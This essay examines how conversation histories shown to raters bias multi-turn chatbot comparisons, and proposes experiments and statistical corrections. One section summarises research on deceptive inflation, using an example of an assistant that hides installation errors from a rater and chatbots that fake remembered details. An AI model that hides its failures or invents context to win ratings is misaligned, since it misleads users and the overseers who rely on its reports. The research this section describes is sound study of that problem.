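When a third system writes the history for two competitors, both receive the same μ and α. Subtracting one score from the other cancels these terms but leaves the difference in β. On CoQA, β is about −2.4 points for DeepSeek and +1.8 for Qwen, so the formula predicts that a third system's history will reduce DeepSeek's lead over Qwen by 4.2 points. Models' β values on the two benchmarks are only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so a correction estimated from one kind of task may not suit another.

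DeepSeek's five-point lead is useful to someone who uses one model for the whole conversation, and the smaller lead is useful to a company that switches models partway through. Readers are misled when a study measures the lead after a switch and they assume it applies to conversations with a single model.

The five-point lead is also an imperfect measure of ordinary use, because the CoQA questions come from recorded conversations between people. Li, Gao and colleagues found on a similar benchmark that such questions can stop making sense after a model's own answers. Answers from a more accurate model should keep the conversation closer to the original, which may be why some models improved after another model's answers.

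Models from the same company may have less trouble continuing each other's conversations. Switching between GPT-5 models made no significant difference on CoQA, which Khraishi and colleagues attribute to shared conventions. But most switches between companies also made no significant difference on CoQA. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained about 10 points when it continued conversations from either of the two larger GPT-5 models.

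Researchers could tell a model that it is taking over another model's conversation. Khraishi and colleagues suggest a short handoff instruction but don't test one. An experiment with a different kind of unwanted history suggests that instructions may not be enough. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models on two benchmarks. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, and Shnaidman then tried various ways of undoing the effect. Having the user retract the claim or a system message warn against it fully restored normal answers in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, while deleting the messages did so in all 14. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and the false claims came from the user, so a warning about another model's replies might work better with a stronger model.

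### When a model's own replies do harm

A model's own earlier replies sometimes make it do worse, so a supplied history can help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied tasks in which the user reveals the requirements a few at a time. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, first completed the conversations normally. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, but replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had each model write its last reply again.

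Over 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, they rose by 0.069, and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original reply. Shortening the history therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received all the requirements at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That share is high partly because they had chosen conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference. Most earlier replies may therefore be harmless, while an occasional one, such as a premature answer or a wrong assumption, may cause most of the decline in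 performance.

The effect of the history also depends on the task. In an additional test on their Chinese benchmark, Ye and colleagues fixed the history for all models. Including the assistant's replies helped models remember a detail the user had mentioned in passing, such as owning a cat. When the user kept revising figures, models did better with only the user's messages, because they had no outdated figures of their own to copy. The history made little difference on tasks where the model should hold off until certain conditions are met.

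So an off-policy history can make replies either better or worse. If A's earlier replies are accurate, B may avoid mistakes it would have made in its own conversation, and the comparison will overrate B. If A's replies contain an error that B wouldn't have made, B may repeat the error and lose a comparison it would have won in its own conversation.

### What one system's conversations can reveal about another

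Reinforcement learning researchers call the general problem *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well one system would do from records of what other systems did. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) applied it to chatbots in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, so that people wouldn't have to hold new conversations with every new system.

The method gives each recorded conversation a weight:

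weight = how often the new system would produce the conversation / how often it occurs in the records

The weighted average of the recorded scores then estimates the new system's score. Suppose A suggests lentils in 80% of its conversations and salmon in 20%, while B does the opposite. To estimate B's score from 100 of A's conversations, each lentil conversation gets a weight of 0.25 and each salmon conversation a weight of 4. The 20 salmon conversations carry 80% of the total weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 31 of B's own conversations. If A never suggests salmon, its conversations can't be used to estimate how well B does in salmon conversations, whatever the weights.

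The weights also multiply from turn to turn. If B is four times as likely as A to have written each of five replies, the conversation gets a weight of 4⁵, or 1,024, and a few such conversations can dominate the estimate. Jiang and colleagues cite a mathematical limit under which the error of every method of this kind grows with these ratios. Records from one system are therefore informative about another only where both could plausibly have produced the same conversation.

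Two chatbots almost never write exactly the same sentence, so Jiang and colleagues estimated the weights with a language model that can recognise similar text. Conversations between human ticket agents and customers were no use for judging booking chatbots, because the agents almost always booked the right flight and the chatbots often didn't. The researchers instead collected 2,400 conversations between people and 24 chatbots. When they estimated each chatbot's scores from the other 23 chatbots' conversations, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the scores people had given.

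A second experiment, on 29 small-talk chatbots, tested records from less similar systems. The average correlation was 0.97 with conversations from all the other chatbots, but fell to 0.65 when the researchers removed the chatbots most similar to the one they were evaluating. Keeping a random tenth of the data instead gave 0.73, so a small amount of varied data worked better than data that excluded the most similar chatbots.

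A shared history is less demanding than this, because B writes the reply that raters judge and only the history comes from elsewhere. The result is therefore a fair measure of how B continues A's conversations. Whether it also applies to B's own conversations depends on how likely B was to reach the same point by itself. The two systems may well have written much the same thing in one ordinary exchange about dinner. But after ten turns in A's style, with A's assumptions and perhaps one of A's mistakes, B may be in a conversation that its own users would almost never have.

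Weak systems in FFAEval mostly continue from other systems' replies, so their scores are the least informative about how they would do alone.

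## What happens when a system has information the rater cannot see

A rater who reads the right transcript may still not see everything in the system's input. Some chatbots carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and some replace a long history with a summary. Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea, and the chatbot suggests a dish without prawns because the user mentioned an allergy in March. A rater who sees only today's conversation can't tell whether the chatbot used the earlier mention of an allergy or left prawns out by chance.

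Raters sometimes have information that the system lacks. *G-Long* breaks old conversations into short facts, such as "user, like, hiking", and generates each reply from three of these facts and the current session. Raters in its human evaluation read all the earlier sessions in full. One rival system also received the full history, yet raters preferred G-Long's reply to that system's in 54% of 50 comparisons, which is too close to even to show a difference.

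G-Long's replies therefore had a context mismatch in every comparison. It's fair to count this against G-Long, because users also remember what they said in March, and a system that has discarded that information should lose votes for it. Random display is unfair because a system loses votes for failing to follow a conversation that the study never showed it.

When the system has information the rater cannot see, the rater has to guess what is missing. If developers then train the system on the rater's votes, it can learn to exploit those guesses.

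### How guesses become rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Each attempt at a task has a true value, G, which depends on everything that happened. The rater sees only part of it and has a belief about the rest, expressed as probabilities. The attempt's apparent value, G_obs, is its average value under that belief. When the rater compares two attempts, the votes follow the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model:

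P(rater prefers the first) = s(β × (G_obs of the first − G_obs of the second))

Here β measures how reliably the rater picks the attempt that looks better. Standard training assumes the rater saw everything, so with enough votes it favours the system that looks best on average, which may not be the best one.

The rater overestimates an attempt by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a trained system can fall short of the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the trained system more than the best system, and it looks better to them. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the trained system less than the best system, but its true value is lower.

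Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The values below are illustrative.

As an example of deceptive inflation, suppose the assistant can hide error messages. A skipped installation is worth 0, a failure with an error message −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the step, so the rater values the outcome at −0.5. By hiding a failure, the assistant raises its apparent value from −4 to −0.5 while lowering its true value to −5. Hiding failures stops improving the assistant's rating only if the rater thinks that at least 80% of such logs hide a failure.

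As an example of overjustification, suppose a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. The assistant can turn on detailed logging, which shows that the installation worked but fills the screen with text the user doesn't want. A success with an empty log is worth 6 to the user, a success with a detailed log is worth 5, and a skipped installation is worth 0. If the rater thinks an empty log means success only half the time, they will value it at 3. The assistant then learns to produce the detailed log, and the user gets 5 instead of 6.

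Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such votes produces a system that isn't the best, that system shows at least one of these failures. For any system, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals its apparent value minus its true value. This difference is larger for the trained system than for the best one, because the trained system looks at least as good but is worth less. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the best system's, or its average underestimate smaller, or both.

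Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a threshold. A worse system can come out ahead only if raters' errors favour it by at least the better system's true lead. When the history shown is chosen at random, the threshold is similar but uses twice the true lead, because each history appears only half the time.

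A chatbot with memory could fail in both ways. It might write "since you're allergic to shellfish" with no record of an allergy, and a rater who can't see its memories might give it credit for remembering. Or it might begin every answer by listing what it knows about the user, which would reassure the rater and waste the user's time.

### When the history is wrong as well as incomplete

Lang and colleagues consider raters who are missing information. Under random display, the rater also gets false information, because only one of the two systems had the conversation shown. Part of the theory still applies, including its definitions of the two errors, because it allows the rater to hold any beliefs whose probabilities add up to 1. For example, a rater could be certain that system B suggested lentils when it actually suggested salmon, and so underestimate B's advice to cook for twelve minutes.

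The full theorem also assumes that the same attempt always looks the same to the rater. Random display violates this assumption, because chance decides whether B's reply appears below the salmon conversation or the lentil one. Training then doesn't learn the average apparent value, because averaging win rates isn't the same as averaging the log-odds behind them. In the earlier example where A's average win rate is 44%, averaging the log-odds would give 41%.

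The theory also assumes that what the rater sees of an attempt depends only on that attempt. This assumption fails under random display because the conversation above B's reply may come from A. The same salmon advice can look fine against a rival that also suggested salmon and wrong against one that suggested lentils, so B's reply has no single apparent value.

Lang and colleagues also show that the gap between apparent and true value disappears on average if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. But such a rater could give correct feedback without seeing anything, just by working out how good the system usually is. The result therefore doesn't help in a blind comparison, where raters are supposed to find out which system is better.

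Another difference is that an assistant can hide its own errors, whereas a chatbot can't choose which history the study shows. It can only learn to write replies that rate well with either one. Generic replies do this, as the packing example showed, and so do replies that repeat their context, such as "the salmon I suggested takes twelve minutes". Repeating context resembles overjustification, because the extra words help a rater who hasn't seen the suggestion but not a user who has just read it.

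### Users and automatic evaluators disagree about memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers written with and without memories about the people rating them. The 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, software retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants saw only the question and the two answers, but they could check personal details against their own lives. After quality checks, 821 judgements remained, including 148 ties.

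Memories didn't reliably make the answers better. When the models were told to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged as much personal detail as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memories suggested noon, when the participant was usually most productive, but the participant much preferred the answer without memories. Another participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The model had to ask what "them" meant when it had no memories, but with memories it assumed a trilogy of films, and the participant slightly preferred that answer. An outside rater who couldn't see the memories might not have understood why the model assumed the question was about three films.

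The study may overstate how much memories matter in ordinary chats. For each participant, the researchers chose the 15 of 100 answer pairs in which memories had made the most difference. They also told participants that the answers differed in how they used memory, which may have made them more alert to it.

The researchers then tested automatic evaluators on 291 comparisons in which participants had called one answer "much better". These included GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge and Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the answers both with and without the memories in its input. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the agreement expected from an evaluator that chose answers with memories as often as the tested evaluator did but otherwise picked at random.

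| Evaluator | Chose the answer with memories | Agreed with participants | Agreement expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | | |
| Always choosing the answer without memories | 0% | 55.0% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the memories | 67.2% | 58.1% | 48% |
| Skywork, shown the memories | 81.1% | 52.9% | 47% |
| Skywork, not shown the memories | 19.6% | 58.8% | 53% |

Skywork's preference reversed even though the answers were the same, so the change came from the context. The shift is far larger than the one LLM judges showed in *Contextualized Evaluations* when background was added, but it comes from a single reward model with 8 billion parameters.

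The memories seem to have changed which kind of answer Skywork favoured without making it better at picking the answers people wanted. It did about six points better than random picks in both conditions. Its agreement with participants was higher without the memories, but with 291 comparisons the margin of error is nearly six points, so neither score clearly differs from 55.0%. Participants also preferred the answers without memories slightly more often, so any evaluator that leans the same way will agree with them more.

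Training a simple reward model on participants' own choices worked better. Its predictions matched the choices of people who weren't in its training data 72.8% of the time. That is about as good as could be expected, since participants who had made a clear choice picked the same answer 73.9% of the time when they repeated the comparison three days later. More headings and greater length were the strongest signs that a participant would prefer the answer with memories. Participants also liked relevant memories and disliked answers that assumed too much about them.

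A rater who sees an old conversation but not a later update may do worse than one who sees no history. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) found this with LLM judges in *PERSEVALBENCH*. In one scenario, a user insists on a fully online college course, then gets regular working hours and says a hybrid course would be fine. The correct reply recommends a hybrid course, but a judge that has seen only the earlier conversation has good reason to reject it.

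In 50 scenarios, five judges wrongly objected to 12.4% of correct replies when they saw the full history and 20.8% when they saw only the final request. When the researchers removed only the turns that justified the reply, the judges wrongly objected to 67.6%. When they removed the same number of unrelated turns instead, the figure was 14.4%, so the shorter history didn't cause the increase. The study's two human annotators, who always saw the full history, wrongly objected to an average of 5.5% of correct replies in a larger sample. If people react to missing turns as the judges did, a chatbot that correctly remembers an update could lose votes for it.

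### What it costs to show everything

*G-Long*'s raters needed 15 to 20 minutes per item, so one person would take about 38 to 50 hours to judge all 150 comparisons between G-Long and its three rivals. G-Long won 64%, 52% and 54% of its comparisons with these rivals, and the overall result just missed statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.058). Telling a true win rate of 54% from an even split would require about 1,200 comparisons, which would take 300 to 400 hours at this speed, even with one rater per item.

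Raters could read much faster if they saw only G-Long's input, which was three facts and the current session. But then they wouldn't notice if earlier information was missing from it. If two systems used different facts, raters would also need to see both sets, and some differences might reveal which system was which. With real users, the memories are also private.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids much of this problem by having people judge answers to their own questions, since they already know the history. But only one person can judge each answer this way, and people aren't very consistent. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they gave the same verdict in 68% of them.

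*RLHS* (2025) proposes another option, which is to collect feedback after people see how the advice turns out, when they have less to guess about. A user who has cooked the salmon knows whether twelve minutes was right, whatever the chatbot had in its memory. This takes longer, and it works better for cooking times than for advice whose results take years to appear.

### What a reward model would learn

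No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on votes collected under random display, so the effects of random display on training can only be inferred. They would depend on which conversation the developers store with each vote.

Suppose A's advice about Lisbon's slippery pavements loses to a generic packing list because the rater saw the Prague conversation. If the developers store A's reply with the Lisbon conversation it was written for, they train the reward model to score good, specific advice below generic advice.

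If the developers store the Prague conversation instead, the reward model at least learns something true, that advice about Lisbon is a bad answer for someone going to Prague. But this is of little use, because a chatbot normally continues its own conversation. The reward model also can't learn from the vote which of two replies that both fit the conversation is better.

The reply from the hidden conversation would also win some comparisons, about 23% with the penalties in the example where A's average win rate is 44%. Direct preference optimisation would make the chatbot more likely to give these winning replies after conversations they weren't written for. Nearly two-thirds of them would come from B, the more generic system, so the chatbot might learn to pay less attention to what the user had said.

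A developer who used Skywork as the reward model would probably get a chatbot that brings up memories too often if Skywork were given the memories, and too rarely if it weren't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* didn't test this, since it only predicted people's choices and didn't train a chatbot on them.

In principle, developers could correct for what raters believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Ordinary training chose the wrong action in all four. The corrected version chose the right one in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. The correction can fail because votes don't always contain enough information. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so developers can't learn from the votes how much the rater would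 mind losing them.

Real raters' beliefs are harder to know. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes estimating what the rater thinks the system did and applying the feedback to that. The paper mentions an early experiment in which people watching a simulated robot hand on video sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval was a sound judgement about grasping, but training applied it to putting the hand in front of the ball. Similarly, a rater who sees the lentil conversation and rejects "twelve minutes, skin side down" is right about lentils, but the vote contains no information about B's advice on salmon.

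## How to measure the bias and remove it

Researchers could test whether random display misleads raters by keeping two replies fixed, changing only the history above them, and checking whether the votes change. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with human raters, though it needs only recorded conversations and enough people to read them.

### The same replies under three displays

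The researchers would collect conversations as Petrova and colleagues did, with each system keeping its own history. They would then pick a later turn at random from each conversation and save the two replies to it. One group of raters would see the pair under A's history, a second would see it under B's, and a third would see each reply at the end of its own conversation. No rater should see the same pair twice, because someone who has read about both the lentils and the salmon knows why one of the replies looked odd.

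The third group reads two conversations and the others read one, so the page layout could also affect the votes. One fix is to give every group two columns, much as Huang and colleagues do in the own-history prompt for their LLM judge. In the first group, both columns would contain A's conversation, one ending with A's reply and the other with B's. The layout would then match across groups, but raters will probably skip the duplicate and so still read less than the third group.

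The own-history display can also lead a rater who liked A's earlier suggestions to vote for A's column even when B's last reply is better. To measure this bias, researchers could choose points where one reply fits both conversations and end both columns with it. Any consistent preference for A's column must then come from the earlier turns. Supporters of this display may want to count that preference, since A wrote those turns, but a study that claims to compare single replies should report it separately.

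A fourth group could test the shared-history design on the same questions. In half of the comparisons, B would answer again after A's conversation, and raters would compare the new reply with A's. In the other half, the roles would be reversed. This changes what the systems write, so it wouldn't isolate the raters' reaction, but it would show whether shared and separate histories produce the same winner. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* proposes a related experiment in which a model answers one final message after the full history, after the user's turns only, and after no history.

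### Why two win rates aren't enough

A random-display study already contains the first two conditions. In the earlier example, A won 71% of comparisons under its own history and 17% under B's, or about 0.9 and −1.6 in log-odds. With d for A's true lead, and a and b for the penalties on B's and A's replies, the study has found that:

d + a = 0.9

d − b = −1.6

These are two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first gives a + b = 2.5, so the study has measured the sum of the penalties. It hasn't measured how they divide between the systems, and the answer to who is better depends on that. Every row of this table would produce the same 71% and 17%:

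| A's true win rate | B's penalty (a) | A's penalty (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 41% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 17% | 2.5 | 0 |

More votes would make the two rates more precise without ruling out any of these rows.

If a mismatch with the history never helps a reply, A's true win rate must still lie between its win rates under the two histories. Suppose A wins 64% under its own history and 55% under B's. Then A is better, whatever the penalties are and however much they vary from turn to turn. This check also works on old random-display data if the records include the source of each history. In the running example, it doesn't show which model is better, because the range from 17% to 71% includes 50%.

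The third condition, which shows each reply after its own history, determines d. If A wins 60% of these comparisons, d is 0.41. B's penalty is then 0.90 − 0.41, or about 0.5, and A's is 0.41 + 1.59, or 2, which match the penalties used to generate the example. The bias in the headline result can be calculated more simply, without a statistical model. A wins 60% with own histories and 44% on average under random display, so random display lowers A's win rate by 16 points.

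### Why a home-advantage correction doesn't work

Reading two conversations is expensive, so a researcher may prefer to correct for the history with a regression. Statisticians have long done this for home advantage in sport. Turner and Firth (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to software for fitting these models, give the equation:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + δ × z

Here z is 1 if A has the advantage and −1 if B has it, and δ is the size of the advantage. In their example of seven baseball teams, playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35, so a home team would win about 57% of games against an equally good opponent.

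For random display, z would be 1 under A's history and −1 under B's. Scale AI's term for the model that a user is already talking to has the same form. With only two systems, the regression estimates A's lead as the average of the two log-odds, (0.90 − 1.59) / 2, or about −0.34. This is a win rate of 41% for A, so B still leads. The estimate of δ is 1.25, the average of the two penalties.

The regression estimates A's lead as d − (b − a)/2. This is negative when b − a > 2d, which is exactly when the uncorrected average also puts the wrong system ahead. So in a two-system study, the regression can't correct a wrong winner. It does undo the shrinkage when the penalties are equal. If both are 2, for instance, it turns 54% back into 60%. In the running example, where the true figure is 60%, it makes the estimate slightly worse, moving it from 44% to 41%.

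δ is the same for both systems, which is a problem when a specific system faces a generic one. A shared effect is often good enough in sport, although Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that a single home effect may fit only because there is too little data to show that teams differ. Their model treats a team at home and on the road as two different competitors. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the advantage of playing White in chess grow with the average strength of the two players, though the evidence for this growth, from 11,802 decisive games, was inconclusive. But either player would still get the same advantage from White, so Glickman's model wouldn't solve the problem.

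Home and away results also aren't enough to work out how teams would do at a neutral venue. *The influence of removing home advantage on the Chinese Football Super League* compares the 2019 season, which had home and away matches, with matches at neutral venues in 2020. After allowing for the strength of both teams, a team scored 0.38 fewer goals away than at home in 2019, and 0.36 fewer at a neutral venue than at home. Taking the midpoint between home and away would have given a drop of only 0.19. The seasons may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that the unbiased value lies halfway between two biased ones. The own-history display is more like a match that both teams play at home, which is possible in a chatbot study though not in football.

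With three or more systems, researchers can partly work around the problem. Suppose A and B also compete against C, which is as good as B but loses 1 in log-odds when its reply follows another system's history. A beats C 80% of the time under A's history, and B beats C 73% of the time under B's. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first cancels C's penalty, because C's reply is out of place in both cases. The difference is 0.41, which gives the correct 60% for A against B.

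This works only if C's penalty is the same in A's conversations as in B's. If A's conversations are detailed and B's are vague, C's replies will probably clash more with A's. With a penalty of 1.5 in A's conversations and 1 in B's, the estimate for A would rise from 60% to 71%. Three systems give six win rates for five unknowns (two differences in quality and three penalties), which leaves one win rate to check the assumption.

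A study that includes the own-history display can fit both penalties directly:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + a × x − b × y

Here x is 1 when both replies appear under A's history, y is 1 when both appear under B's, and both are 0 when each reply follows its own history. A leaderboard could use the expensive display for only a sample of its comparisons and estimate the penalties from those. For the correction to be accurate on the remaining comparisons, the sample should include the same kinds of questions and conversation lengths.

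### How many judgements the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a ten-point gap between two displays, such as 45% under one and 55% under the other. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The required sample is about 392 independent judgements per condition. That is twice the 196 that Liu and colleagues calculated for telling one win rate from 50%, because both rates are uncertain here.

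If five people judge the same pair of replies, their judgements aren't fully independent. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study many people in a few hospitals. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, the protocol for a trial in Yemen, multiplies the result of the formula above by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. In a preference study, m is the number of raters per pair, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike their judgements of a pair are. With five raters and an ICC of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so each condition needs about 706 judgements, or 142 reply pairs.

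This assumes that each condition has different reply pairs. The experiment uses the same pairs in every condition, so some of the variation between pairs cancels, as it does when every hospital in a trial tries both treatments. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a multiplier for such designs, which in this notation is 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη. Here ρ is the correlation between judgements of one pair under the same display, and η is the correlation between judgements of that pair under different displays. If both are 0.2, the multiplier falls to 0.8 and each condition needs 314 judgements. If ρ is 0.2 but η is 0.1, each condition needs 510 judgements.

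Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) warn in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* that small changes in these correlations can increase the sample a trial needs. In their model η lies between zero and ρ, but in this experiment it could be negative, because the pairs from very different conversations, such as lentils and salmon, should help A most under A's history and hurt it most under B's. Researchers would do better to plan for at least 706 and not count on any saving.

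Three conditions with 706 judgements each require 2,118 judgements in total. This would take about 39 hours at 67 seconds per vote, the time Smith and colleagues' readers needed for two short chats. It would take 530 to 706 hours at the 15 to 20 minutes per item in *G-Long*, so it makes sense to start with short conversations.

A gap as large as 71% versus 17% would show up in a pilot with a few dozen judgements per condition. In a pilot that small, A might win every comparison under its own history, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite, so the researchers should also report the counts.

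Finding no gap would be harder to interpret. With 392 independent judgements per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the test could miss a bias large enough to decide a close contest. Such contests are fairly common. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found that 17.6% of Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates within ten points of 50%. Lee recommends calling a comparison underpowered, rather than treating the models as equal, when it has too few votes to detect a plausible difference, and the same advice applies when comparing two displays.

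### Cheaper controls

Some studies balance the source of the history instead of comparing displays. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give worse medical advice when a caregiver asks for it, using 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. In the main experiment, a simulated caregiver responded to each model's own advice, so the conversations diverged. As a check, the researchers had every model write the next reply to the same history in each case, with each model supplying the history for an equal share of cases. An LLM judge still found more inappropriate advice from every model when the caregiver pushed for it.

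Six models were tested in all three fields. Ranked by a simple average across the fields, their order under pressure was almost the same in both experiments, with only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swapping places. That swap may mean nothing, because the two experiments measured failure differently. The check also left out turns that came after inappropriate advice, so it couldn't show how a model builds on its own mistakes.

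Balancing the source is a sensible precaution because it stops any one model from writing all the histories. It worked especially well in this study because the main question was how each model changed under pressure, and the calm and pressured conversations for each case came from the same source. Balancing helps less in a study that ranks models against each other. With six models, each one continues its own conversation in about a sixth of the cases and another model's in the rest, and some models may be better than others at continuing another model's conversation. Under random display, balancing can't correct for unequal penalties, as the 44% in the running example showed.

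Showing raters only the user's turns removes the assistant's words but keeps much of what the user wanted. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* searched 8,133 conversations for requirements such as a budget or a location, using simple word rules. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from PRISM, a public collection, the user expressed at least one kind of requirement earlier and didn't repeat it in the last message. Raters who see all the user's turns can still check a reply against those requirements.

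Raters who see only the user's turns can't check a reply to "Reflect on your response", which Huang and colleagues give as an example of a follow-up without details. GPT-5 classified 33.1% of later user turns as this kind of follow-up. It classified another 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and raters can often judge replies to those from the user's turns alone. Hiding the assistant's turns may make raters too lenient on replies to the first kind, as Siro and colleagues found with film recommendations.

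The user's messages can also reveal the hidden history. If the user asks, "Can I use frozen fillets?", a rater can guess that somebody suggested fish, and the advice about lentils looks wrong again. Users who follow one system's conversation more closely than the other's will write more messages that fit it, so hiding the assistant's turns only partly hides the source.

Warning raters that a reply may come from another conversation is easy, but none of the studies discussed here tested it. Even a fairly effective warning might not be enough. If it halved both penalties in the running example, A's reported win rate would rise from 44% to 51%, still well short of 60%. A short note about what each system had suggested would probably help more, because the rater could then judge the salmon advice in context. The note is a simplified version of the own-history display, and its wording could favour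 one side. Researchers could test the warning and the note on extra groups of raters in the main experiment.

### Using self-contained turns as a check

Another check can use existing votes, because context contamination should nearly vanish on the 36.4% of later user turns that Huang and colleagues classify as self-contained, such as "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?" According to their LLM judge, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 each answered these turns about as well without the assistant's earlier replies as with them, but did better on follow-ups when given the full history.

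A random-display study can therefore split its later turns into two groups and compare A's win rates under the two histories in each. Suppose the penalties of 0.5 and 2 apply only to turns that depend on the history, and A's true win rate is 60% on both kinds:

| Turns | A's history shown | B's history shown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained (36.4%) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Dependent on the history (63.6%) | 71% | 17% | 44% |
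| All later turns | 67% | 33% | 50% |

A gap that appears only in the second row would be good evidence of contamination. If the self-contained turns also have a large gap, there is another cause. Raters may prefer a reply whose headings and tone match the conversation above it, or the labels may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 label turns after reading one logged history, but a study with two histories should count a turn as self-contained only if it is self-contained in both. Researchers should also label the turns before they look at the votes. The share of self-contained turns probably falls as conversations get longer. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, the last message left out a kind of requirement stated earlier in 36.5% of commercial conversations with two user turns and 72.2% of those with five or more. Both histories contain these requirements because they come from the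 user, but the increase suggests that later messages depend more on what came before.

Dropping all the other turns and publishing only the 60% from self-contained turns would shrink the sample, since finding 392 self-contained judgements per condition would take about 1,077 judgements of later turns. A bigger problem is that the study would no longer test how well a system builds on its own earlier replies. If A's advantage lies there, its lead on self-contained turns will be smaller than its real lead.

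### What to report about the histories

For each turn, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends separate records of the user's latest message, everything the user has asked for so far, and the assistant history and system context that the model received. A preference study also needs a record of what the rater saw. A paper that compares systems over several turns should include the following:

- Say whether each system continued its own conversation, a shared one or one it inherited from another model, and who wrote the user's messages. If the user was reading only one system's replies while writing, say which.
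- Give the rule for choosing the displayed history, and the number of comparisons under each source.
- Report win rates and ties separately for each displayed history, with the first turn on its own.
- Describe any memories, summaries or instructions that a system received and raters didn't see.
- Give the number of reply pairs, the number of raters per pair and how far they agreed, so that readers can work out the real margin of error.
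- Report the results for self-contained turns, and explain who labelled them and how.

Ties matter because a mismatch can turn two equally good replies into an easy choice. A study that drops ties will therefore drop more comparisons under one display than under another. Counting a tie as half a win avoids this. Butler and Whelan note that this method breaks the statistical model's assumptions but can work well in practice for estimating strengths.

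Researchers who release their votes should include both histories with each vote and label the one the rater saw. Developers could then exclude mismatched votes from their training data, and other researchers could show the same replies to new raters, with each reply following its own history.
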